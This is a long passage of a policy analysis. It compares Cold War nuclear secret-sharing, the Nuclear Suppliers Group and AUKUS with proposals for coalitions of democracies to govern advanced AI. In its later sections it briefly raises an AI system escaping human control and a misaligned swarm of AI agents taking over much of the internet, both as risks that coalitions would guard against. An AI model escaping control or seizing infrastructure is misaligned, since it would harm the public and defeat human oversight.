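Ten days before the test, Eisenhower had suggested a different rule for sharing secrets. According to the White House's *President Eisenhower's Press and Radio Conference #179* (1960), he would never give away information that was still secret from the Soviet Union. But if the Soviets already had the information, he found it hard to understand why the United States should not help allies that stood firmly with it. Under this rule, an ally would not have needed to have a bomb already.

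The idea was not adopted. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, protested in *Letter From Khrushchev to Eisenhower*. The White House announced that it was not preparing any change to the law, according to ICAAD's *Atomic Energy Act*, a briefing for the president. Congress could also veto a military atomic agreement within 60 days. Ramey, the Joint Committee's executive director, admits in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that secrecy had sometimes prevented full discussion of such questions. A memorandum in the National Security Archive includes the complaint that the committee seemed to trust only Britain with nuclear cooperation.

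At a news conference after the French test, Eisenhower called it "only natural" that first Britain and then France had built the bomb (The American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference*, 1960). He attributed this partly to national pride and hoped the large nations could stop others from following. But he left office without deciding whether to help France. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the question explains that any help would set a precedent for other NATO countries.

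People worried most about the precedent that American help for France would set for West Germany. If Washington helped France because France was determined to have a bomb, a later West German government could make the same argument. West Germany was a large ally on the front line, but it had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, and the Soviet Union strongly opposed any German access to them. In 1957 and 1958 the French, Italian and West German defence ministers planned nuclear work together, until de Gaulle stopped it.

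President Kennedy did less for France than Eisenhower had considered doing. His administration signed an agreement with France in July 1961 (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, *Agreement for Cooperation for Mutual Defense Purposes with the Republic of France*, 1961). It allowed the exchange of information for defence planning, training, judging enemy capabilities and developing aircraft and missiles that could carry American warheads, but excluded weapons, weapon parts and nuclear material. At the hearing on the agreement, Senator John Pastore asked whether it changed the policy of not helping France develop its bomb, and a State Department official said it did not. Although France had already exploded a bomb, it received essentially the same terms as West Germany, Greece and Turkey, which had not.

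Britain again got more. In December 1962 Kennedy and Macmillan met at Nassau, in the Bahamas, after the United States had cancelled a missile that Britain was relying on. Kennedy agreed to sell Britain Polaris submarine missiles. Britain would supply the warheads and submarines and assign the force to NATO, except when its supreme national interests were at stake. Kennedy offered France missiles on similar terms, but de Gaulle publicly refused in January 1963. France had neither suitable submarines nor warheads, so the offer was worth much less to it, and de Gaulle did not want French weapons under NATO command.

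### Consultation instead of possession

For the other allies, the United States proposed a Multilateral Force. In its best-known version, 25 ships would carry 200 Polaris missiles, with crews from several NATO countries on each ship. West Germany would help pay for and run the fleet without having its own nuclear weapons. But the United States would keep a veto over firing the missiles, so critics asked what the allies would gain.

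*Nuclear Arms in Europe*, a February 1963 press report held by Papers Past, records Kennedy's view of another problem with removing the veto, which was the difficulty of polling 15 nations on firing nuclear weapons at a moment of danger. He doubted that the allies could get more for the time being than a greater voice in planning. Britain also disliked the fleet. *Anglo-American Nuclear Weapons Cooperation After the Nassau Conference* describes how British governments tried to thwart it and protect the independence of their own force. Some British officials hoped to work with France instead. President Johnson stopped pushing the plan in December 1964, and it faded away.

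In December 1966 NATO gave its members the voice that Kennedy had mentioned by creating a Nuclear Planning Group, in which West German, Italian and other ministers could discuss plans and guidelines for nuclear use. West Germany got a permanent seat. The American president still decided whether to use American weapons, but allied ministers could influence the plans beforehand. France, which had just left NATO's military command, stayed out. Britain already had a similar arrangement with the United States. *A matter of joint decision* examines a June 1958 agreement on how the two governments would consult before using American nuclear forces based in Britain.

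Once the Multilateral Force was abandoned, the United States and the Soviet Union could agree on a wider rule, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968. It recognised as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They promised not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. The other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The United States held that the treaty allowed both NATO consultation and American warheads on allied soil, as long as Americans kept control of them. West Germany signed in 1969.

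Under the 1958 law, building a bomb had helped Britain qualify for American assistance. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty reversed that incentive by recognizing only states that had tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear powers. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response.

### Did exclusion slow allies or push them to build?

American secrecy probably slowed Britain down. British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the American bomb, went home with a good understanding of it. But Britain still had to work out how to produce the plutonium and engineer a weapon, and it tested its first bomb seven years after the United States did. Corner thought Britain gained two years of knowledge in 1958, which gives a rough idea of what it had been missing. Secrecy also did not keep the Soviet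 Union, the main rival, behind Britain, the excluded ally. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, three years before Britain, though the comparison is imperfect because it had spies and spent heavily.

The claim that exclusion made Britain build its own bomb is weaker. Arneson records that Britain announced its plans for large plutonium reactors while the two countries were still negotiating, before Congress passed the 1946 Act. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* gives three motives: the Soviet threat, distrust of the United States and a wish to remain a great power. The Act can only have increased the distrust. But Britain wanted a weapon that no other government could withhold, and its refusal of American bombs in 1949 suggests that more sharing would not have been enough to stop it building its own.

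France's 15-year wait also had several causes. The Nuclear Museum's *French Nuclear Program* (2017) says that strict American secrecy forced France to develop its bomb independently. But French politicians were also slow to decide that they wanted one, and secrecy cannot explain the years before they did. The CIA's *The French Nuclear Weapons Program* dates work relevant to weapons to about 1954 and the decision to complete a bomb to 1958. Guy Mollet's government had promised not to seek nuclear weapons, and the National Security Archive (2006) notes that the policy changed after his government fell in 1957.

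West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Greece and Turkey also received no design secrets, and none of them built a bomb, so looking only at Britain and France exaggerates how often exclusion leads to one. These five countries had American protection, training with American weapons and eventually some part in planning. West Germany also had its 1954 promise and Soviet hostility to consider. These influences can't be separated with so few countries, but most allies accepted exclusion from the core when they got something else they valued.

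### Where the leaks came from

The best-known atomic spy, Klaus Fuchs, was a German refugee who became a British citizen and went to the United States with the British mission in late 1943. From Los Alamos he gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. But he had started passing secrets in 1941, while he was working in Britain and before Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement.

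Theodore Hall, an American whom the project hired from Harvard at 18, offered information about the same bomb to Soviet intelligence in late 1944. His reports helped the Soviet Union check what Fuchs had provided. David Greenglass, an American soldier who worked as a machinist at Los Alamos, passed on sketches of parts. If the United States had kept British scientists out of the laboratory, the Soviet Union would have lost Fuchs, its best source there, but would still have had Hall and Greenglass.

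Admitting Britain seems to have added some risk. The British mission at Los Alamos had only about two dozen scientists, while thousands of Americans worked there. One known spy in such a small group is a much higher rate than the handful known among the Americans. A single case can't establish that British scientists were generally riskier, but it shows that a small delegation can do great damage if its members see the most valuable material.

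The Americans had also relied on British assurances about Fuchs's background. The 1946 Act required the Federal Bureau of Investigation to check people before they saw restricted data. The 1961 agreement with France set minimum security standards and let each side specify which categories of people could see what it shared. These rules address the weakness Fuchs exposed better than limiting the number of countries would, though a background check could still miss someone like Hall, who had little past to investigate.

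The two kinds of spy had different political effects. Fuchs's arrest helped to end the talks on sharing bombs with Britain. American distrust grew again in 1951, when Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who had served on the Combined Policy Committee, fled to the Soviet Union. Greenglass's arrest in 1950 could not get the United States excluded from the project, because the project was American. A junior member of an AI coalition would be in Britain's position if one of its testers leaked a threat finding.

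### Where the comparison with AI fails

The biggest difference is who holds the technology. Under the 1946 Act, a government commission owned all the fissionable material in the United States and every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. Companies ran plants under contract and had to accept frequent inspections. Nobody could patent an invention that was useful only for nuclear weapons, and inventors had to report such work to the commission. The secrecy rules covered nuclear data no matter who produced it. The U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission* still prohibits sharing that data with other nations unless the law authorises it.

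Truman and Eisenhower controlled the nuclear secrets they refused or offered to allies. A president today can restrict access to an American AI model, as Britain's testers found in September 2026, but the model belongs to a company. The president could not hand its weights to an ally in the way that American scientists handed over weapon designs in 1958. A company usually doesn't need a treaty to sell access abroad, and it has a commercial reason to sell to as many customers as it can. Zelikow and colleagues, who discuss the limits of older arms control analogies, want a public institution of a kind the Combined Policy Committee did not need, one that can work inside and outside the companies while protecting their intellectual property.

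A stolen secret is also more useful in AI. Fuchs saved Soviet scientists time, but they still needed uranium, reactors and years of industrial work to build a bomb. Someone who steals the weights of a finished model needs only enough chips to run it, and may be able to rent them. Today's chip supply is roughly equivalent to Britain's stockpile of Congo ore, but AI chips have far more civilian uses than uranium had in 1947, so controls on them affect many more buyers.

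AI also advances faster than nuclear weapons design did. Britain waited 12 years between the 1946 Act and the 1958 agreement, and American designs were still worth having when it regained access. Open-weight AI models catch up with closed ones within months, so an ally that had to wait even two years for readmission would probably find the models it had asked for obsolete.

It was also easier to tell which countries qualified. A nuclear explosion happens on a specific date and other countries can usually detect it, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty could use one to separate nuclear-weapon states from other countries. AI has no comparable event, so a government would have to choose a benchmark or an amount of computing power as the threshold, and developers might pass either within a year.

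NATO's nuclear stockpile is a closer parallel to how allies get access to AI today. Allied pilots trained to carry warheads that stayed in American custody, much as an ally's testers can use a model whose weights stay on the developer's computers. But the allies never used those warheads, while an ally's banks and hospitals might rely on a hosted model every day. Losing access would therefore hurt the ally immediately, and a company could cut off access as easily as a government could.

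## How two later clubs admit members: the Nuclear Suppliers Group and AUKUS

In May 1974, India set off its first nuclear explosion, using plutonium it had made in a reactor from Canada with heavy water from the United States. Both countries had meant their exports for peaceful use. The test exposed a gap in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which India had never signed. The treaty required inspections of exported nuclear material and equipment but did not mention technology, and France, a major exporter, had refused to sign it. The main exporting countries responded to the test by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which now has 48 member governments and sets common conditions for nuclear exports.

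AUKUS is much smaller and newer than the NSG. Australia, Britain and the United States announced it in September 2021 as a way to share military technology. The NSG has a written list of factors to consider when assessing applicants, and any member can block a newcomer. AUKUS has no application procedure, and its three founders needed years to make it easier to share technology with each other.

### A suppliers' club with a rival inside

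Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, preferred a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters to a large public conference, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). Seven countries met in London in 1975: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan.

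Kissinger's advisers took it for granted that the Soviet Union should take part, although it was America's main rival. It exported little nuclear equipment at the time but could easily export more, and it had followed the NPT's norms in its own dealings. The advisers were less sure how Moscow would react to being the only communist government among American allies. One way to reassure it was to describe the seven founding members as the nucleus of a larger group. In 1976 East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia joined, along with four Western European countries.

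Including a rival, the Soviet Union, in the Nuclear Suppliers Group carried little risk because members had few secrets to share. They agree on a list of controlled items and on the promises a buyer must make, and each government then decides on export licences under its own law. They also tell each other when they refuse to sell certain items, so that a buyer cannot simply try the next supplier. An enemy might learn something from these notices, but far less than from a bomb design. Leaving the Soviet Union out would have given buyers an alternative supplier outside the group. An AI coalition that only coordinated chip exports could likewise include a rival.

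France, an ally, was harder to recruit. French diplomats feared that they would appear to join a cartel of nuclear "haves", or be isolated in the meetings. West Germany would take part only if France did. In April 1975 Kissinger therefore promised the French foreign minister that the group would decide by consensus, keep its meetings confidential and leave existing contracts alone.

The promise brought France in but weakened the rules. Canada wanted suppliers to insist on inspections of all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, not only those that used the imported goods. France refused, and the United States did not press the point. The group was inactive from 1978 to 1991 and adopted Canada's condition only in 1992, after the Gulf War revealed the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme. The need for consensus delayed the most important rule by 17 years, though a group without France and West Germany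 would have had much less to enforce.

### How a government joins

All members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group must agree before it invites a new state, under a 1993 procedure described in NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. Even observers need every member's consent. When deciding on an applicant, members should consider five factors, "among others", according to the group's account of its rules in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), a document from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. India met some of the five factors when it applied in 2016.

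| Factor | India in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Can supply items on the group's lists | Yes |
| Follows the group's guidelines | Declared in May 2016 that it would |
| Has export controls in law to enforce them | Yes, and members had noted improvements in 2008 |
| Belongs to the NPT, a regional nuclear-weapon-free treaty or an equivalent, with inspections of all facilities where appropriate | No; it had nuclear weapons and allowed inspections only of civilian facilities |
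| Supports efforts against the spread of weapons of mass destruction | Disputed; it had stopped testing but had not signed the treaty that bans tests |

The group has grown slowly, and its most recent new member, Serbia, joined in 2013. Companies have no seat, although members invited industry representatives to workshops in 2019 and 2024. Any state can declare that it will follow the guidelines without joining, as Israel, Namibia, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates have done. The declaration gives the state no rights, and the group does not check whether the state keeps to it. Members still get some of what they want from outsiders without giving them a veto.

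### India gets access but no seat

India obtained most of the trading benefits eight years before it applied for membership. In 2005 the United States announced plans for civilian nuclear cooperation with India, but the 1992 rule blocked them because India would not open its military facilities to inspectors. The United States asked the group for an exemption. India agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, accept inspections of the civilian ones, tighten its export controls and continue its pause in nuclear testing.

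Austria, China and New Zealand were the main holdouts when the group met in September 2008, according to the news report *Atomic Club Votes to End Restrictions on India*. Condoleezza Rice, then secretary of state, made at least two dozen calls in two days to win support. President Bush reportedly spoke to President Hu Jintao of China, and the Chinese delegation stayed away on the last day, according to the Pacific Forum, a research institute. The German chair then announced that the group had approved the exemption by consensus. A government that disliked the decision could let it through without voting for it, and the strongest member could pressure others into doing so.

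Some members wanted trade to end automatically if India tested another bomb, and New Zealand said it would expect the exemption to become "null and void". But the text provided only for a meeting. The group needs unanimity to withdraw a privilege as well as to grant one, so a single member could stop it from cutting off trade, as the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, pointed out. Each government could still halt its own exports.

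The exemption is still in use. In July 2026 Australia agreed to sell uranium to India (Dutta, 2026, *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years*). India can buy from members for its civilian reactors, but it has no vote on the rules. An associate with access to a hosted model would have much the same status in an AI coalition.

India asked for full membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016, and Pakistan applied soon afterwards. When the group met in Seoul that June, Indian officials counted at least 32 countries that had spoken in India's favour, according to The Hindu. China tried to prevent any discussion, and Brazil and Turkey wanted the group to agree on criteria first. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and Switzerland raised the fact that India had not joined the NPT, and India's application went no further.

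China's chief arms control official, Wang Qun, denied that China had opposed India, saying that the entry of countries outside the NPT had never been on the agenda. In an interview published by the Chinese Foreign Ministry, Wang called NPT membership "a mandatory standard" and warned that repeated exceptions would make the system collapse. The group's written factors are less strict, since membership in a regional treaty or an equivalent also counts. Argentina joined the group in 1994 and Brazil in 1996, both before joining the NPT. But they had given up nuclear weapons under a regional treaty and accepted inspections of all their facilities, which India had not done. Wang was probably wrong that the NPT itself is mandatory, but right that admitting India would be a bigger exception than any the group had made for a newcomer.

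China also had political reasons to object. It is India's rival and Pakistan's close partner, and it supplies Pakistan with reactors, which breaches the group's rules according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG Membership Proposal Would Undermine Nonproliferation*. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *NSG Launches Two-Step Intergovernmental Process* (2016), China asked the group to agree on a formula for all states outside the NPT before considering any of them individually. That would prevent special treatment for India and tie its entry to terms that Pakistan could also use. China had joined only in 2004, and India could have blocked it if India had joined first.

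Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who had chaired the group, tried to deal with this problem in December 2016. His draft listed nine commitments for applicants outside the NPT. The last was a promise not to block later applicants of the same kind, so that India could not join and then veto Pakistan. The Arms Control Association objected that the terms would require almost nothing new of India, and that Pakistan would still need its own trade exemption. It also argued that Pakistan had responded to India's 2008 exemption by speeding up its production of bomb material. Supporters of admission saw a benefit in bringing India's exports under the group's rules, since, as the Carnegie Endowment (2016) noted, India and Pakistan could both produce highly enriched uranium and plutonium.

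The Nuclear Suppliers Group was still discussing the applications in 2021, according to its *Public Statement of the 2021 NSG Plenary*. India was still gathering support in June 2026, when Slovakia backed its bid (India Gazette, *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach*).

A coalition could avoid this deadlock by requiring consensus to change its rules but only a two-thirds majority to admit members. Under that rule, India would have needed 32 votes from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 48 members, and it might narrowly have been admitted if every country that spoke for it had also voted for it. But founders like France may refuse to join without a veto over every decision, including who joins later.

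### Why three allies could not share quickly

AUKUS has two pillars. Pillar I is a plan to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers other advanced military technology, including AI, quantum devices, hypersonic weapons and undersea drones. The three governments negotiated in secret and announced the membership after they had settled it. France, which lost a large submarine contract with Australia as a result, recalled its ambassadors from Washington and Canberra.

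The United States, Britain and Australia had been close allies for decades, but American export law still treated British and Australian engineers as foreigners. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, a company usually needs a licence to send military equipment or technical data abroad. Showing a controlled drawing to a foreign colleague can count as an export even inside the United States, and the colleague generally needs permission to share the drawing further. A joint project with dozens of suppliers could therefore need many licences.

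Congress provided for an exemption in December 2023, on condition that Britain and Australia had export controls comparable to American ones. To share more freely with the United States, Australia had to accept tighter limits on sharing with others. A law it passed in March 2024 made it an offence in some cases to give controlled technology to a foreigner inside Australia without a permit. The exemption took effect on 1 September 2024, almost three years after the AUKUS announcement.

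Even then, the exemption applied only to approved companies, universities and government bodies, so admission in practice depended partly on each organisation. The exemption also left out a list of sensitive technologies, including much missile technology, which overlaps with Pillar II's work on hypersonic weapons. An AI coalition could likewise approve particular laboratories and testing teams in each member state, which would also limit the number of people who could leak information.

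Secrecy rules added another delay. American officials can mark a document as closed to all foreigners, and an export exemption does not remove that marking, so someone with authority over the document still has to approve its release. The people who will read it need security clearances, and each government has to be satisfied with the others' checks. Engineers from an allied country need these approvals even when a treaty commits their governments to help each other in a war.

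Besides law and secrecy, a lack of dedicated funding also held back Pillar II, according to the United States Studies Centre's *AUKUS Pillar II is failing in its mission*. Apart from an innovation competition, the Centre found no funding in the three defence departments specifically for near-term Pillar II work, so it was unclear where investment would go.

### Joining a project instead of the club

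In April 2024 the three defence ministers said they were considering Japan as a partner on Pillar II projects, without full membership. That September the three leaders said they were also consulting Canada, New Zealand and South Korea about the same kind of partnership. The ministers' criteria included technology, money, industrial strength and the ability to protect sensitive information.

Admitting partners project by project had several advantages for the founders. They did not have to reopen the new exemption, which Congress had written for Britain and Australia, to cover four more countries. They could also keep the submarine work separate, which mattered for New Zealand because it bars nuclear-powered ships from its waters. Japan was still creating a security clearance system that would cover workers in private companies, and a single project would expose fewer secrets while that system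 developed. If a partner proved careless, the founders could leave it out of the next project without expelling it. Partners, however, would have little say over which projects the founders chose.

The United States Studies Centre called the invitations premature because the founders had not yet organised their own funding. Progress has been modest. In October 2024 operators in Australia and the United States remotely controlled each other's uncrewed systems across the Pacific. In July 2025 Japan joined the three members in a trial that used sound signals to direct a large undersea drone (Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements*).

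Even the founders were not certain to continue on the same terms. Britain and Australia had already reviewed AUKUS when CSIS's *The AUKUS Inflection* called for an American review, and the Pentagon began one in June 2025. At a ministers' meeting that December, officials said the reviews were over and the work of delivery could begin, according to Naval Today's *AUKUS goes full steam ahead as partners shift from review to delivery* (2025).

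On 30 May 2026 the three countries announced Pillar II's first "signature project", which will develop equipment for undersea drones and start delivering it in 2027 (Australian Department of Defence (2026)). In the department's *AUKUS Pillar II Advanced Capabilities webinar transcript* (2026), an official argued that the partners were developing technology faster together than any could alone, and said industry played an integral role. The claim about speed is hard to check, partly because some of the work is classified. ASPI's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), published in December by an Australian think tank, credits Pillar II with useful arrangements for cooperation and experiments, but would judge it by what it delivers. As of mid-2026, AUKUS still had three members.

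### What the Five Eyes adds

All three AUKUS members belong to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, along with Canada and New Zealand. Britain and the United States signed its founding agreement in March 1946, a few months before Congress cut off nuclear cooperation. Australia, Canada and New Zealand had become partners by 1956, and no country has joined since. The members' intelligence agencies routinely exchange intercepted communications and post staff to each other's offices, and they have had decades to learn how well the others keep secrets.

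That trust came partly from dealing with failures. In the late 1940s, decoded Soviet messages showed that someone was passing secret Australian government documents to Moscow. The United States stopped sending classified information to Australia in 1948. Australia set up a security service, ASIO, the following year with British help, and American sharing gradually resumed. In 1985 Washington cut back the intelligence it gave New Zealand in a dispute over visits by ships that might carry nuclear weapons, but New Zealand stayed in the alliance. Members could lose some access and later regain it, which works better for intelligence that is shared continuously than for model weights a member already holds.

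An AI coalition could use these habits of vetting and counter-intelligence, although they do not show that members are skilled with AI. They also did not make other kinds of sharing automatic. Britain and Australia still needed an exemption from American export law after more than 60 years in the alliance, and Canada and New Zealand remained outside AUKUS.

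## Proposals for a core of democracies

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay predicting that AI would surpass people at almost all intellectual work within a few years. He proposed two groups of countries in response. A tight alliance of democracies would develop this AI together, much as Britain and the United States had pooled their atomic bomb projects under the Quebec Agreement. Britain would belong partly because Google DeepMind is based in London, and Japan and South Korea because of their place in the chip supply chain. A broader group, including non-democracies, would receive peaceful uses of the technology in return for not building their own. The Quebec Agreement is an awkward precedent for junior members, because Congress ended Britain's nuclear partnership three years after Roosevelt and Churchill signed it.

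That December, Zelikow and colleagues also proposed an inner and an outer group, but gave the inner group a narrower job. They compared AI that outperforms people to a summit, and took no position on whether governments should push for it. They wanted governments to start with a "base camp" from which they could at least assess the worst dangers and prepare defences.

### Four circles, from secret work to open science

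The inner circle would study hostile AI, including models that an enemy state trains on military or criminal data. Zelikow and colleagues doubt that companies would do this work on their own, because it is unlikely to be profitable and companies lack governments' intelligence on attackers. The circle would also study how people might lose control of a highly capable model.

| Circle | Members | Work | China's place |
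|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition for AI defence | The American and British institutes at first, then selected allies | Building and testing hostile uses of AI, and developing countermeasures | Outside |
| Compute suppliers' group | States that control choke points | Rules on the supply of chips and other hardware | Welcome if it creates a safety institute |
| Wider community of institutes | National AI safety institutes | Common safety problems and guidance | Could take part |
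| Scientific forum | Experts from about thirty countries | A shared account of the evidence | Already taking part |

The inner circle would give regulators relevant information but not regulate companies itself. Zelikow and colleagues accepted the US and UK governments' decision to put civilian institutes in charge. They expected the habits and laws of national security work, including the arms export rules that slowed AUKUS, to obstruct international cooperation.

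The suppliers' group could offer its members benefits as well as restrict sales. One version is modeled on Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's 1953 offer to help other countries with civilian nuclear technology if they gave up military uses. The leading AI producers would share the benefits of safe AI with other members in return for domestic safeguards on AI, and could enforce the bargain by withholding hardware. In another version, companies would provide the benefits in exchange for the government support they need to build more advanced AI. Zelikow and colleagues endorsed neither, because governments had not yet settled how to deal with the companies that control the technology.

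They hoped a separate inner circle would help settle an argument over whether China should take part in cooperation among safety institutes. Some people wanted to keep China out because part of the research is sensitive. If only the inner circle does that research, Chinese testers can attend the wider meetings without seeing it. For the suppliers' group, Zelikow and colleagues point to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where allies that work together on nuclear defence are members alongside other states.

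Nuclear export controls are only a partial precedent for chip controls. The Soviet Union could help write the nuclear rules because they mostly constrained other countries, whereas American chip controls mainly target China, which would be unlikely to help enforce them. A suppliers' group that included China could agree on how to treat other buyers, such as countries with insecure data centres, but the United States and its allies would have to coordinate their controls on China separately.

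The outermost circle already existed. Britain had set up a panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to write the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. China and others wanted to move the work into the United Nations, where Zelikow and colleagues feared political pressure and delay. They instead suggested a partnership with the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, or a secretariat within the network of safety institutes. China belonged to neither, so either option would need a special arrangement to keep it involved.

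### Who is ready, willing and able

Zelikow and colleagues' essay gives a fair idea of what they mean by "ready, willing, and able", though it doesn't define each word. A member needs technical teams, secure computing facilities and a way to vet the people who use them. Its government also has to accept building harmful models, which they call "fraught, humbling, and morally challenging". According to Zelikow and colleagues, no government had the teams or the infrastructure in late 2024, so the founders would not have met these requirements then. The United States had only begun to build secure computing at its national laboratories.

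Zelikow and colleagues argue for starting with the American and British institutes because the two were already testing models together. They also cite the character of the companies, their workforces and the distribution of key scientists. None of these reasons favours the Five Eyes as a group, so Australia, Canada and New Zealand would each have to qualify on merit, as would an ally outside the alliance.

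They wrote that whether and how to approach other allies might be the hardest and most important choice of 2025, but they named no candidates. Their test probably gives a clear answer for some countries. The Netherlands belongs in the suppliers' group because of ASML, but having a company that makes lithography machines does not prepare a government to handle dangerous models. France is harder to place because it has Mistral's engineers and its own nuclear secrets to guard, but its governments have often refused arrangements that Washington controls.

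The inner circle stays small because of what it handles. Zelikow and colleagues also argue for beginning with a few countries because controls open to every state have a poor record. They find the history of the biological and chemical weapons treaties discouraging, and that of nuclear non-proliferation mixed. Even the first American–Soviet nuclear agreement, a partial ban on tests, took 18 years.

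### Amodei's coalition

In June 2026, Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a much larger coalition with a different purpose. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, whose statement on the February 2025 Paris AI summit had called for democracies to keep the lead in AI. He expects AI to become the dominant source of military and economic power, and compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He also fears that AI could make repression permanent. He therefore argues that the most powerful nations should be democracies, or that there should at least be strong protections against AI-driven repression.

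Members would trade chips and chipmaking machines freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would adopt compatible rules for testing models. Their police and intelligence agencies would work together against misuse, such as terrorists' attempts to build biological weapons. Shared standards for approving medicines could bring AI-developed drugs to patients sooner. Members would also help each other through economic crises if AI destroyed many jobs. For mutual defence, they would share intelligence and make sure they had enough AI-powered drones, cyberdefences and classified computing power.

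Amodei does not include model weights in the list of what members would receive. This makes a large coalition more practical, because a careless member would have no shared weights to leak. Intelligence and classified computing are harder to protect in a group meant to grow, and Amodei does not propose tiers to limit who gets them.

The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and then admit countries that are less naturally aligned but prepared to meet its standards. Members would make joining more and more attractive and staying outside less so. Ideally, every country would eventually join. Each state would keep full authority over its own affairs, and Amodei proposes no council or voting rule. In practice, the governments that control chips would decide who gets them.

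Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a commercial interest in keeping chips from them. But he also asks for mandatory tests and a government power to block releases, which would burden his own company. His proposal is not entirely independent of the Hoover essay, because he thanks two of the essay's four authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jason Matheny, for comments on drafts.

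By autumn, Amodei had given China a larger role. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had advanced drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He proposed three steps to slow the pace. First, companies would give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check their compliance. China would remain outside the coalition and without access to the coalition's chips, but would take part in negotiations.

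*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, mainly outlines legislation. On foreign governments, Amodei restates the plan for the United States to work with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and welcomes a new American–Chinese hotline for reporting incidents. He still thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. He also backs three bills on the chip trade.

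In the November plan, allies contribute mostly by passing laws. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, points out that Amodei means his principles for laws outside the United States too. One principle would let a government stop a company from training a model as well as from releasing it. An American law of this kind would apply to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Allies such as Canada or Italy could use the same law to keep a dangerous American model off their own markets, but they would depend on Washington to stop a company in California from training it.

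### Dangers that cross the coalition's borders

*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), written for the Toda Peace Institute, a research organisation, responds to Amodei's June essay. Ryan argues that a biological weapon designed with a frontier model threatens people whatever side their government is on, as would an AI system that escaped human control, and concludes that governance has to reach as far as the risks do.

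Ryan argues that a coalition would struggle if it left out much of the world. Inspectors need to go where the risks are, which may not be where governments already trust each other, and states need some part in shaping the rules they are expected to follow. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's inspections included rivals for these reasons. Ryan also points out that Amodei's essay mentions developing countries only once, as possible recipients of benefits, although many have weak cyberdefences and hospitals that could not cope with a sudden outbreak.

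Ryan wants the United Nations General Assembly to start work on verifying frontier AI before the next major leap in capability. The states most exposed to biological and cyber risks would play a central part in setting testing standards. A body with wider legitimacy than any single coalition would have authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

The strongest reply is that such a body could take far too long to create. Ryan concedes that verification has always been difficult for biological and cyber threats, and recalls that talks on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft after a decade of work. Ryan sees this as a reason to begin early, but Amodei wrote in September that a badly misaligned swarm of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.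 Even if he is wrong by several years, a decade of talks would be too slow. A global body would also need American agreement to restrict American models, and the 2001 rejection suggests that could be hard to get.

A small coalition can also protect outsiders, because the companies that could cause global harm are in only a few countries. If coalition members make American developers remove a model's ability to help with biological weapons, people in Kenya and Peru are safer too, although their governments had no vote.

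One of those countries is China, and Ryan's objection is hard to answer in its case. A coalition of democracies cannot make Chinese developers test their models, and chip controls may slow those developers without making them more careful. Amodei partly concedes this with his September plan to negotiate with authoritarian governments. Zelikow and colleagues would bring China into discussions of safety, but the institutes and scientists in their outer circles could only advise. Ryan's objection is therefore most persuasive for common rules for developers, and less so for the secret defensive research, because opening that research to every state would spread knowledge that is meant to stay secret.

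Other critics object to the rivalry itself. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Amodei for treating China as an existential threat instead of a country of people with ordinary hopes and fears. Anthropic has said it hopes democracies can secure "a commanding lead by 2028" to avoid a destabilising close race. A decisive lead might discourage a rival from racing, but announcing the goal two years ahead could also persuade the rival to hurry while it still has a chance.

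### Democracy as an admission test

Amodei does not say who would decide whether a country is democratic enough. If the founders decide, they may judge useful allies leniently. They could instead rely on outside ratings, such as those of Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries on political rights and civil liberties. But a rating depends on where its makers set the cutoffs, and founders are unlikely to accept a system that might one day exclude them.

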